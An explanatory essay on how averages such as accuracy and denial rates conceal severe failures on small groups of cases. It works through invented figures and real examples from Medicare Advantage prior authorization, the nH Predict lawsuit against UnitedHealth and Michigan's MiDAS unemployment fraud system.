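# Why aggregate performance metrics hide worst-case failures from the owners of decision systems

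## Decision systems, their owners and what an average can hide

A decision system is a rule, a statistical model or an AI system that makes, or largely determines, decisions about many cases. Banks use such systems to grant loans, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and hospitals use them to identify patients who may be developing sepsis. The system's owner is the organisation that runs it, can change it and is responsible for it. Owners rarely read individual decisions because there are too many. Instead, they watch a few aggregate metrics, each a single number that summarises performance over all cases, such as the share of decisions that were right or the share of applications refused. These metrics can look good even when the system fails badly on a small share of cases.

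*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction where judges consult a risk score before trial. According to the paper, most decision systems of this kind rest on models that developers benchmark for predictive accuracy, and no mechanism holds anyone accountable for good results once the system is in use. One of its examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many hospitals had installed. When outside researchers checked it in 2021, it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

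The arithmetic is easier to show with a hypothetical example and invented figures. Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to low-income tenants and uses software to read each application and decide whether to pay. The city is the system's owner.

### Accuracy, error rate and base rate

Each application has a true answer (the tenant qualifies or does not) and a decision (the software pays or refuses), so there are four possible outcomes. Statisticians call what a system is designed to detect a "positive". The city's software is designed to detect tenants who do not qualify, so a refusal is a positive decision.

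| | Software refuses | Software pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant does not qualify | True positive: correct refusal | False negative: money paid in error |
| Tenant qualifies | False positive: wrongful refusal | True negative: correct payment |

The wrongful refusal is one example of a wrongful adverse decision, which is a refusal, penalty, debt or detention imposed on someone who should not have received it.

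Accuracy is the number of correct decisions (true positives plus true negatives) divided by the total number of decisions. The error rate is one minus accuracy. An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which is the share of cases that are actually positive, here the share of applicants who do not qualify. If one applicant in a thousand does not qualify, software that pays everybody is 99.9% accurate but detects no unqualified applicants. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, a paper from 2000, gives the same 99.9% for a classifier that always picks the most common class. If only 2% of the applicants to a hardship fund qualify, software that refuses everybody is 98% accurate but denies money to every applicant who qualifies.

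Accuracy also carries a hidden price list. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, make it explicit. Let a false positive cost *c* and a false negative cost 1 − *c*. The expected cost per case is then

R = *c* × (share of cases that are false positives) + (1 − *c*) × (share that are false negatives).

When *c* is one half, R is half the error rate, so accuracy equals 1 − 2R. Anyone who ranks systems by accuracy therefore gives the two kinds of error equal weight, whether or not they mean to. In criminal sentencing, that means treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Flores and colleagues conclude that accuracy is meaningful only when the two errors are equally harmful, the base rate is stable and people agree on the trade-offs, and that these conditions rarely hold. Yet when they used a language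 model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 research conferences, accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, including FAccT, a conference devoted to fairness and accountability.

### How a small group disappears into the total

An overall error rate is a weighted average. Divide the cases into groups, and

overall error = sum over groups of (group's share of cases) × (group's error rate).

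In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) writes the same identity for any score an evaluator might choose. The overall average is the sum of each group's average score multiplied by that group's share of the cases. The algebra is uncontroversial, but its consequences are easy to underrate.

Say the city decides 100,000 applications a year. In 98,000 of them, the tenant has one employer and one lease, and the software errs 1% of the time. The other 2,000 have unusual circumstances, such as wages that change every week, a move in the middle of the month, or a lease in a relative's name, and the software errs 40% of the time. The supplier then delivers an update.

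| Group | Cases | Error before | Wrong decisions before | Error after | Wrong decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 1% | 980 | 0.5% | 490 |
| Unusual | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 55% | 1,100 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.78% | 1,780 | 1.59% | 1,590 |

Accuracy rises from 98.2% to 98.4%, but 300 more of the unusual tenants get a wrong answer, and the software is now wrong about most of that group.

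Ordinary cases outnumber unusual ones 98 to 2, or 49 to 1, so a one-point drop in the error rate on ordinary cases offsets a 49-point rise on unusual ones. In this example, the half-point improvement on ordinary cases means that the error rate on unusual cases could have risen from 40% to just under 64.5% without lowering overall accuracy. If the updated software had got every unusual case wrong, its accuracy would still have been 97.5%.

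The city should still install the update if a wrong answer hurts everybody equally, since 190 fewer people would get one. But the city can't tell from the accuracy figure that it had a choice to make.

Some metrics, such as the refusal rate, hide more than accuracy does because opposite errors cancel out instead of adding up. Software that wrongly refuses 500 tenants and wrongly pays 500 others has the same refusal rate as a perfect system. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes the same effect in simulated survey respondents, where a sample can match the population's mean but be wrong about every subgroup if the errors offset each other.

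Real model updates can also raise the average score while making performance on some questions worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public test questions. They asked each model each question 50 times because a language model's answer may vary between runs. They called a question reliably worse if its share of right answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall passed a statistical test. They compared three upgrade paths on three sets of questions. The average rose in six of the nine comparisons, and in those six between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. On olympiad mathematics, the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average by 7.3 points, but 6% of the problems got reliably worse. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the same procedure found essentially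 no reliable changes when Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the version labels a thousand times.

They had chosen question sets on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong, so these percentages are not rates for everyday use. But an owner who tests less thoroughly would miss many of the regressions. Across the nine comparisons there were 202 reliable regressions, and a single run of the old and new model on each question showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of them. There is also no dependable shortcut for finding them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as the new model's own confidence, that would predict which items get worse after an update, but the best sign varied with the task.

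A fall in one group's score needs checking before anyone calls it a failure. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, studied a training technique that raises average accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but lowers accuracy on some classes of object by as much as 20%. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous or overlapped with another class, and better labels explained many of the reported drops, but some of the damage was real.

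### Errors of unequal weight

So far every wrong decision has counted equally. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, show how much that assumption matters. Suppose 20 of 100 cases are positive. One classifier always answers "negative" and is 80% accurate. A second finds 15 of the 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms, so it is 65% accurate. If a missed positive counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the first classifier's errors total 20 × 9 = 180 and the second's total 5 × 9 + 30 = 75. They convert such totals into a "weighted accuracy", which is one minus the total as a fraction of the worst possible total (here 260). The first classifier gets roughly 30% and the second 71%. The second classifier has the higher weighted accuracy whenever a missed positive counts more than twice as much as a false alarm.

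Giving every error of the same type the same weight is still crude, because one wrongly refused tenant may borrow from a sister for a month while another loses the flat. Two systems for the city's allowance each decide 10,000 applications and get 200 wrong, so both are 98% accurate.

| Kind of error | Harm per error | System A: errors | System A: harm | System B: errors | System B: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
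| Unqualified tenant paid | 1 | 180 | 180 | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified tenant refused, manages | 5 | 19 | 95 | 70 | 350 |
| Qualified tenant refused, loses home | 200 | 1 | 200 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Total | | 200 | 475 | 200 | 6,450 |

System B does more than thirteen times the harm. The harm figures are a judgement, and people can reasonably dispute that losing a home is 200 times as bad as a mistaken payment. If it is only 20 times as bad, System B still does about three and a half times the harm. Lombardo and colleagues concede that these harms are hard to estimate and vary from case to case, but an owner who reports accuracy instead of estimating them is treating every error as equally harmful.

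The direction of errors caused a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. As Liu and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found overall accuracy similar to what the score's maker had reported, and error rates were similar for Black and white defendants. But the errors about Black defendants were disproportionately scores that were too high, which would push a judge towards harsher terms, while the errors about white defendants tended to favour them. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) makes a similar point about police use of facial recognition, where groups can have very unequal error rates even when overall accuracy is equal.

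### What averages are good for

The average is still a useful number, with a long record in its favour that Recht reviews. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical rules with the judgement of clinicians on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. The rules were seldom worse and often better. A later review of 136 such predictions found the mechanical method ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them and the clinicians clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. Recht's explanation is that agreeing to score predictions by averages already settles the result. The best strategy is then to sort people by the available data and predict from the rate at which the outcome occurred among similar people, which is what a statistical rule does.

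Meehl knew that such a rule misses rare exceptions. A table may show that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but a clinician would notice that he has a broken leg this Friday, which the table doesn't record. Few people have a broken leg in any given week, so ignoring broken legs barely reduces the rule's average accuracy. Meehl answered that clinicians who claim to spot exceptions should have those judgments scored too. This is a strong reply, because it is hard to see how to compare two decision-makers except over the body of their work. Recht accepts the logic but resists the conclusion, arguing that a decision's effect on the person concerned matters more to that person than its effect on the average.

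An average can also be estimated reliably from relatively few cases. If the city re-examines 1,000 decisions drawn at random, it will know its overall error rate to within about 0.8 of a percentage point, which is precise enough to detect large differences between years or suppliers. But only about 20 of those decisions will be unusual cases. Suppose eight of the 20 are wrong. The true error rate for unusual cases could then plausibly lie between 19% and 64%, a range that includes the rates for both the old software and the new. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* makes the same point about surveys, where a subgroup of thirty people cannot support a strong claim either way.

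Group figures can mislead even when they are precise. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that a model which does as well as possible for every group will generally not do equally well for all of them, since some groups' outcomes are harder to predict. A gap between groups is therefore not proof of a defect. Sometimes the average is also a faithful summary. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly language models perform across the parts of 19 benchmarks. Pruning the over-represented parts hardly changed the overall score where performance was even, but shifted it substantially where performance was uneven.

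The average is the right measure when errors are small, similar and can be corrected afterwards. A postal service that sorts letters by machine can judge its system by its misrouting rate, because a misrouted letter only arrives a day late. When errors are large, varied or irreversible, the owner can track other measures alongside the average, such as worst-group accuracy (accuracy in the defined group the system handles worst) or conditional value at risk (the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of all cases).

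### Why the owner may not find out

Even competent owners look at the middle of the distribution first. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 public statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said that before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol his team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases in which usage was far higher. That example concerned usage quotas rather than wrong decisions, and heavy users of a paid product notice problems quickly. People subject to a decision system are often in a weaker position because, as Liu and colleagues put it, they can only respond, appeal or contest.

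Owners miss failures for four reasons. Rare cases count for so little in the average that even a severe failure among them barely changes it. The outcome that would reveal an error may never be recorded, as when a bank turns down an applicant and never learns whether that person would have repaid (statisticians call this the selective labels problem). People who receive a wrong decision may not complain, and an owner who counts complaints will then assume they are satisfied. Finally, the test may be too small to contain the failure, since a fault that affects one case in 10,000 will be absent from about nine in ten random samples of 1,000 cases.

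## Medicare Advantage prior authorization: low average denial rates and rarely used appeals

Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans approve more than nine in ten of the requests for care they review in advance. For some kinds of care, though, they deny more than half, and most patients who receive a denial never appeal.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. More than half of beneficiaries have instead joined a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer receives a fixed amount per member and pays for the care. The insurer must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, but the fixed payment may give it a motive to refuse expensive care.

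### Who decides

Under prior authorization, an insurer must approve a service before the patient receives it. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), describes the procedure. A doctor or hospital sends the request with supporting records. The insurer's clinical staff check whether the service is medically necessary and allowed by Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's own criteria. A medical director is responsible for the clinical accuracy of these decisions. Some insurers pay a contractor to review requests, and some use AI in the review. The decision system therefore combines written criteria, staff and software, and the published denial rates do not separate their effects.

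A patient who is denied a service can go without it, pay for it privately or appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

### The average and the services behind it

The insurers report their totals to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed those reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and found that insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024. They denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

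The denial rate depends partly on how many services an insurer chooses to review. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8% of them, Humana received 2.2 and denied 5.8%, and Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. UnitedHealth's rate is three times Elevance's, but each insurer's total works out to about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for services that it almost always approves. Traditional Medicare reviews only a short list of services, such as non-emergency ambulance rides. It denied 22.9% of those requests in 2024, which came to fewer than one denial per 100 beneficiaries.

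CMS does not collect these totals by type of service, so they do not show which care insurers refuse. A breakdown for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) exists because LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, and its partners asked the Inspector General to investigate, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. The overall figures did not match what their members were seeing. The Inspector General examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers, which account for 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for post-acute and long-term care. Two reports followed in June 2026.

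They cover three kinds of facility. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, often for more than 25 days. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares the results.

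| Requested stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| All services, whole of 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |

A 65% denial rate can have little effect on a 7.7% average when it applies to only a small share of 53 million requests. The patients affected are among the sickest that the insurers cover. A first denial delayed their transfer by five to six days on average. Most of them presumably spent those days in a hospital bed, and many plans charge members for each day there.

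A high denial rate does not prove that the denials are wrong. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital in 2023 and $16,000 for one in a skilled nursing facility. An insurer may reasonably ask whether the cheaper facility would be adequate, and insurers upheld most of the long-term hospital denials that patients appealed. They reversed nearly all the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed, but they denied far fewer of these requests, so an auditor who ranked services by denial rate would review skilled nursing last.

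The service-level figures are also averages, across insurers and patients. MedCity News (2026) reports that CVS Health denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% for all other insurers combined. For skilled nursing, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers' denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Insurers denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else.

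### What appeals can and cannot establish

The 80.7% overturn rate is not a reliable estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong, because patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal. A doctor has more reason to appeal a refusal that seems plainly mistaken than one they half expected, which would make wrong denials more common among those appealed. But appealing also takes time, persistence and usually somebody's help, so a confused patient with no family nearby may never appeal a wrong denial. The overturn rate alone is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

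It is still possible to work out what the appeals leave open. Suppose, for the moment, that every appeal reaches the right answer. Of every 1,000 denials in 2024, patients appealed 115. Insurers overturned about 93 of those, so 93 denials were wrong. They upheld the other 22, which were therefore right. Nobody re-examined the remaining 885. If all 885 were right, the wrongful share is 9.3%, and if all were wrong it is 97.8%. With *a* for the appeal rate and *v* for the overturn rate,

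lowest possible wrongful share = *a* × *v*

highest possible wrongful share = *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*).

The width of the range is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. The overturn rate moves the range up or down but cannot narrow it. Because 88.5% of denials were never appealed, the range is 88.5 percentage points wide, even though it is based on roughly 470,000 appeals.

The same calculation for post-acute care gives ranges of 13% to 77% for long-term care hospitals, 13% to 82% for inpatient rehabilitation and 17% to 99% for skilled nursing. These ranges overlap almost completely, so overturn rates of 36% and 95% don't show that the systems are very different. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024 and won 51% of those appeals. With so few appeals, the range is 0.8% to 99.2%, which gives almost no information about the insurer's denials.

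### Other readings of a high overturn rate

The calculation assumed that an overturned denial was a wrong denial, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that.

A denial may be overturned because the original request lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal, as KFF notes, in which case the first reviewer may have made the right decision on the file available. A trade-press article by Connole also mentions billing-code errors and changes in the patient's condition, and quotes a suggestion that insurers should have to give a reason for each reversal. The patient loses the same days whether documents were missing or a reviewer misjudged a complete file, but the insurer needs a better request form to fix the first problem and better reviewers or criteria to fix the second.

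Insurers can be at fault even when they deny a request over missing paperwork. In its 2022 report, HHS OIG found that some insurers had asked for documents that were unnecessary or already in the file. One insurer denied Botox treatment for a patient's bladder condition, citing missing information about the patient's earlier use of the drug, although it had received those records with the request.

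Insurers may also concede appeals to avoid external review. If the independent reviewer disagrees with an insurer, the disagreement counts against the plan's star rating, the government's public score of plan quality. KFF suggests that an insurer which expects few appeals may find it better to concede them than to let them go further. This explanation still suggests that insurers doubt some of their denials, since a plan that was confident of winning would have little to fear from the reviewer. It also doesn't easily explain the differences between services. Refusals of long-term hospital care are subject to the same external review, yet insurers overturned only 36% of those on appeal. Perhaps insurers concede more readily when the stay is cheaper, but a gap between 36% and 95% probably also reflects some difference in the quality of the first decisions.

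HHS OIG concludes from the 95% figure that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care, and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern. The data support this conclusion but are not enough to estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong.

### A random audit of denials

Estimating that number requires re-examining denials whether or not a patient complained. HHS OIG did this for its 2022 report. It obtained lists of every denial that 15 of the largest insurers issued between 1 and 7 June 2019, and drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials. The auditors grouped insurers by their number of denials, sampled each group separately and weighted the results to represent all 15 insurers. Three of the 250 cases were ineligible, leaving 247.

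Specialists in Medicare coverage rules read every file, and a physician also read those where the decision depended on medical need. If that physician thought the service necessary, or wanted a second opinion, three physicians discussed the case and had to agree before the auditors counted the service as necessary. One physician was enough to find a service unnecessary, so the procedure tended to favor the insurers. The reviewers assessed whether each request met Medicare's coverage rules, and so would probably have been approved in traditional Medicare.

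By that test, 13.3% of the denials were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. The random sample of 247 files therefore gave a range about 10 points wide, while the hundreds of thousands of appeals in 2024 leave a range of 88.5 points. At the 2019 error rate, an insurer that re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen denials could estimate its own share of wrongful denials to within about two points.

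The auditors estimated that the 15 insurers wrongly denied 1,631 requests that week and reversed 343 of those denials within three months, mostly after appeals. About four in five wrongful denials were still in place when the auditors requested the files. Every wrongful denial in the sample that someone had appealed was reversed.

Many of the errors came from criteria that insurers had added to Medicare's own. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it allowed one walking aid every five years and the patient had already received a cane. Another required an X-ray before it would approve an MRI of an injured hand, although the damage might not appear on an X-ray. A patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan that the original request had justified. Rules like the one about walking aids produce the same mistake each time they apply,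 so an owner could find them by reviewing a handful of cases.

In a separate sample of refusals to pay for care already given, the auditors found that one insurer's software had chosen the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside its network. The insurer noticed the fault only when the Inspector General requested the file. It then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

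The 13.3% figure comes from one week in 2019. Starting with coverage in 2024, a federal rule bars Medicare Advantage plans from using prior authorization to restrict coverage more than traditional Medicare does. At the time of the audit, the rules on insurers' own criteria were too vague for the Inspector General to determine whether CMS would have considered some of these denials improper. The 247 cases were also too few to estimate error rates by type of service.

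The audit also casts some doubt on the assumption that a successful appeal means the denial was wrong. KFF's figures for 2019 show that patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. In the audit, only 2.8% of denials were both wrong and reversed within three months. The comparison is rough, because the two sources cover different sets of insurers and the audit's confidence interval for its figure reaches 5.7%. But it suggests that insurers also reverse a fair number of denials that the auditors would have called correct. If that was still true in 2024, even the 9.3% floor is too high.

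### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth depends partly on the difference between an overturn rate and an error rate. In November 2023, the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued the company in Minnesota. They allege that it cut off post-acute care that patients needed by using nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, in place of physicians' judgement. Their complaint claimed that the tool had an error rate of 90%. They based that figure on appeals, alleging that the insurer or a federal administrative law judge reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients challenged.

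Even if the allegation is accurate, 90% is at most the error rate among appealed denials. HHS OIG reported that in June 2024 naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing and denied 14% of the requests it handled. Insurers overturned 97% of the denials that patients appealed. That is a good reason to audit naviHealth's unappealed denials, but neither the 97% nor the plaintiffs' 90% is an error rate for all its denials, and neither isolates the software's errors. Measuring those would require comparing the tool's predictions with the care that patients turned out to need, and finding out how often a prediction settled the decision.

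UnitedHealth denies that it ever did. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool helps inform families and providers about what care a patient may need, that coverage decisions follow CMS criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In a *Joint Status Report* (2025) to the court, UnitedHealth reserved the right to argue that the plaintiffs had failed to complete the mandatory appeal process. If a court accepts that argument, patients who did not complete their appeals will have little chance to challenge the system in court.

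The rulings so far cover which claims may proceed and what evidence the company must hand over. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the court dismissed several claims but allowed two, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, some from as early as 2017, including its analyses of nH Predict and records of its internal AI review board. The judge wanted the earlier records as a baseline because a Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. An order in May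 2026 reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification, and UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September.

### What insurers must now publish

Since 2026, a federal rule that CMS issued in 2024 has required insurers to publish some of their prior authorization results. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and plans sold on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. Each year insurers must post on their websites the percentages of requests they approved and denied, the percentage approved after appeal, and their mean and median response times. They posted the first results, for 2025, by 31 March 2026.

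KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiled prior authorization metrics from the largest insurers. In Medicare Advantage, these insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of the denials that patients appealed. They denied 14% and overturned 47% in Medicaid managed care, and denied 18% and overturned 43% on the marketplace. Of the three programmes, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. Its higher overturn rate is consistent with insurers conceding more readily when they expect external review, although the programmes also differ in their patients and services.

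The Medicare Advantage denial rates for 2024 (7.7%) and 2025 (12%) are not directly comparable. The 2025 figure covers six large insurers and excludes urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by each insurer's membership instead of its number of requests. The weighting alone can make a large difference. If one insurer receives one request per member and denies 12%, and another with the same membership receives three per member and denies 4%, their average denial rate weighted by membership is 8%, but together they deny 6% of requests.

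The required figures omit much of what an outsider would need to find a failure. They combine all medical services other than prescription drugs, so they still hide a 65% denial rate for one kind of hospital stay. Insurers don't have to publish the number of requests or appeals, so an insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected a thousand or received none. Without the appeal rate, nobody can use these figures to calculate even the wide bounds on wrongful denials. CMS separately collects appeal numbers for Medicare Advantage, which are the source of the 2024 series. The median response time for standard requests was about a day in all three markets, but a minority of patients could still have waited very long.

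CMS has begun to close some of these gaps. In its revised template of July 2026, it says it expects insurers to report the underlying counts but doesn't require them to. A proposed rule would require those counts and the number of requests still denied after appeal, but not a breakdown by service. For Medicare Advantage alone, CMS is collecting data by service category in a voluntary pilot, and it intends to make this reporting mandatory from the 2027 plan year. KFF expects the data to take several years to become available. A bill in Congress would also require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they decided with AI or similar technology.

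HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommends that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

In 2025 Massachusetts required private insurers to submit prior authorization counts for each service category. It then banned prior authorization for services including physical therapy and scans for cancer patients. The state's analysis had found that some of these services had many requests and high approval rates. Reviews of those services had been lowering the average denial rate because they refused almost nobody.

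Insurers already hold the records of every request and can sort them by service at any time. But those records don't show whether the denials that nobody appealed were appropriate. CMS could supply part of that information, because its annual audits already include a sample of each audited insurer's denials, and the auditors judge whether each one was appropriate. However, HHS OIG pointed out in 2022 that CMS did not use those judgements to calculate a rate of wrongful denials.

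## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: errors found only by re-examining past cases

In 2016 and 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 62,784 findings of benefit fraud that nobody had appealed. It reversed about 70% of them, according to figures in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Most of those findings had been made without any human decision by the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a computer program the agency used to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015.

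MiDAS cost $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* traces the project to the recession after 2008. The agency had good reason to look harder for fraud. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's Auditor General had found that it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

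### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

Unemployment insurance pays a weekly benefit to people who have lost a job, and they must report any wages they earn while claiming it. Five claimants sued the companies and officials behind MiDAS, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the program worked in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*.

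MiDAS compared employers' records with claimants' reports and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two disagreed. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and those who received notices by mail had 14. MiDAS could not assess intent, but the agency's rules treated a missed deadline as deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

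The program then sent notices of the finding and a bill for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo's former employer said she had quit, and she did not answer the questionnaire that followed. Her bill was $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency demanded payment, then took the person's tax refunds and later part of their wages.

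Many of the mismatches came from how the agency calculated weekly wages. Benefits are weekly, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. When it had no weekly breakdown, the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, a practice known as income spreading. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Spreading the $6,000 over 13 weeks gives about $462 a week, so an honest claimant appears to have hidden seven weeks of wages. The agency found that another claimant, Khadija Cole, had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to the end of June 2014, and billed her $4,706 plus $18,824 in penalties. The court saw evidence of income spreading in her case, although Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

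Other mismatches came from missing records. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes data that apparently never transferred from the old mainframe to MiDAS, and faxed forms that MiDAS could not read. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly told the agency in 2013 that he had quit his job. The agency still accused him of fraud through MiDAS, but its representative conceded at his appeal hearing that there had been no fraud.

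### What the managers could see

The court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, received updates on MiDAS every week or two, but it does not establish which figures they contained. CSG Government Solutions, the consulting company managing the project, monitored the system's performance and did cost-benefit analyses. According to the Free Press, two CSG reports from 2014 mostly praised MiDAS for making the agency more efficient, but noted trouble with converted data.

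This is reasonable evidence that somebody was measuring efficiency, but it does not show that managers judged MiDAS by the number of fraud findings, the penalties collected or the staff saved. All three were easy to observe, though, and appeared to show success. Courthouse News reported that fraud findings rose sharply as soon as the system started. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the state laid off many of the agency's staff in favour of computerised processes. The fund that receives penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to a legislative estimate in the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Those years began around 2011, so part of the growth may predate MiDAS.

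Fraud findings, penalties and staff savings are all measures of output, and false accusations raise each of them. The count of fraud findings includes false ones as well as correct ones. MiDAS made 40,195 of the unappealed findings by itself, and only about 6,000 held up in the later review, so the original count was almost seven times the number that held up. A false finding also adds as much to the penalties as a true one, and because the agency could seize refunds and wages, it collected money whether or not the debt was real. Staff savings grow when nobody spends time checking the findings. A manager could not have learned from any of these numbers what share of the findings would hold up on review.

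Some people inside the agency had doubts. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his recommendations "went unheeded", though the court could not tell which director had received them. He and the head of the modernisation project also investigated an allegation that the agency was treating every overpayment as fraud, and concluded that it was not. CSG had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. That reluctance had probably prevented some false accusations. But CSG also proposed that an examiner review the program's recommendations.

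Moffett-Massey testified that she knew of no real problem with MiDAS beyond an occasional hiccup, and that "it did what we thought it was to do."

### Why few of the accused appealed

Claimants appealed 4,955 of the fraud findings from this period and did not appeal 62,784, an appeal rate of about 7%. The court found that many people did not learn they had been accused until the 30 days to appeal had passed.

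Kohl reports that the agency was reopening claims from as far back as 2007 and writing to outdated addresses. Michelle Davison's first notice came back as undeliverable in November 2014. She phoned in December and gave a new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire. It mailed a second finding there, which she says never arrived. She told the court that she learned of the accusation when the government took her tax refund. Her late appeal succeeded in 2017.

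People who received the letters could still misunderstand them. The new questionnaire omitted the old one's warning that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding. Two notices with different contents had the same title and form number, and neither explained that claimants could appeal late if they had a good reason.

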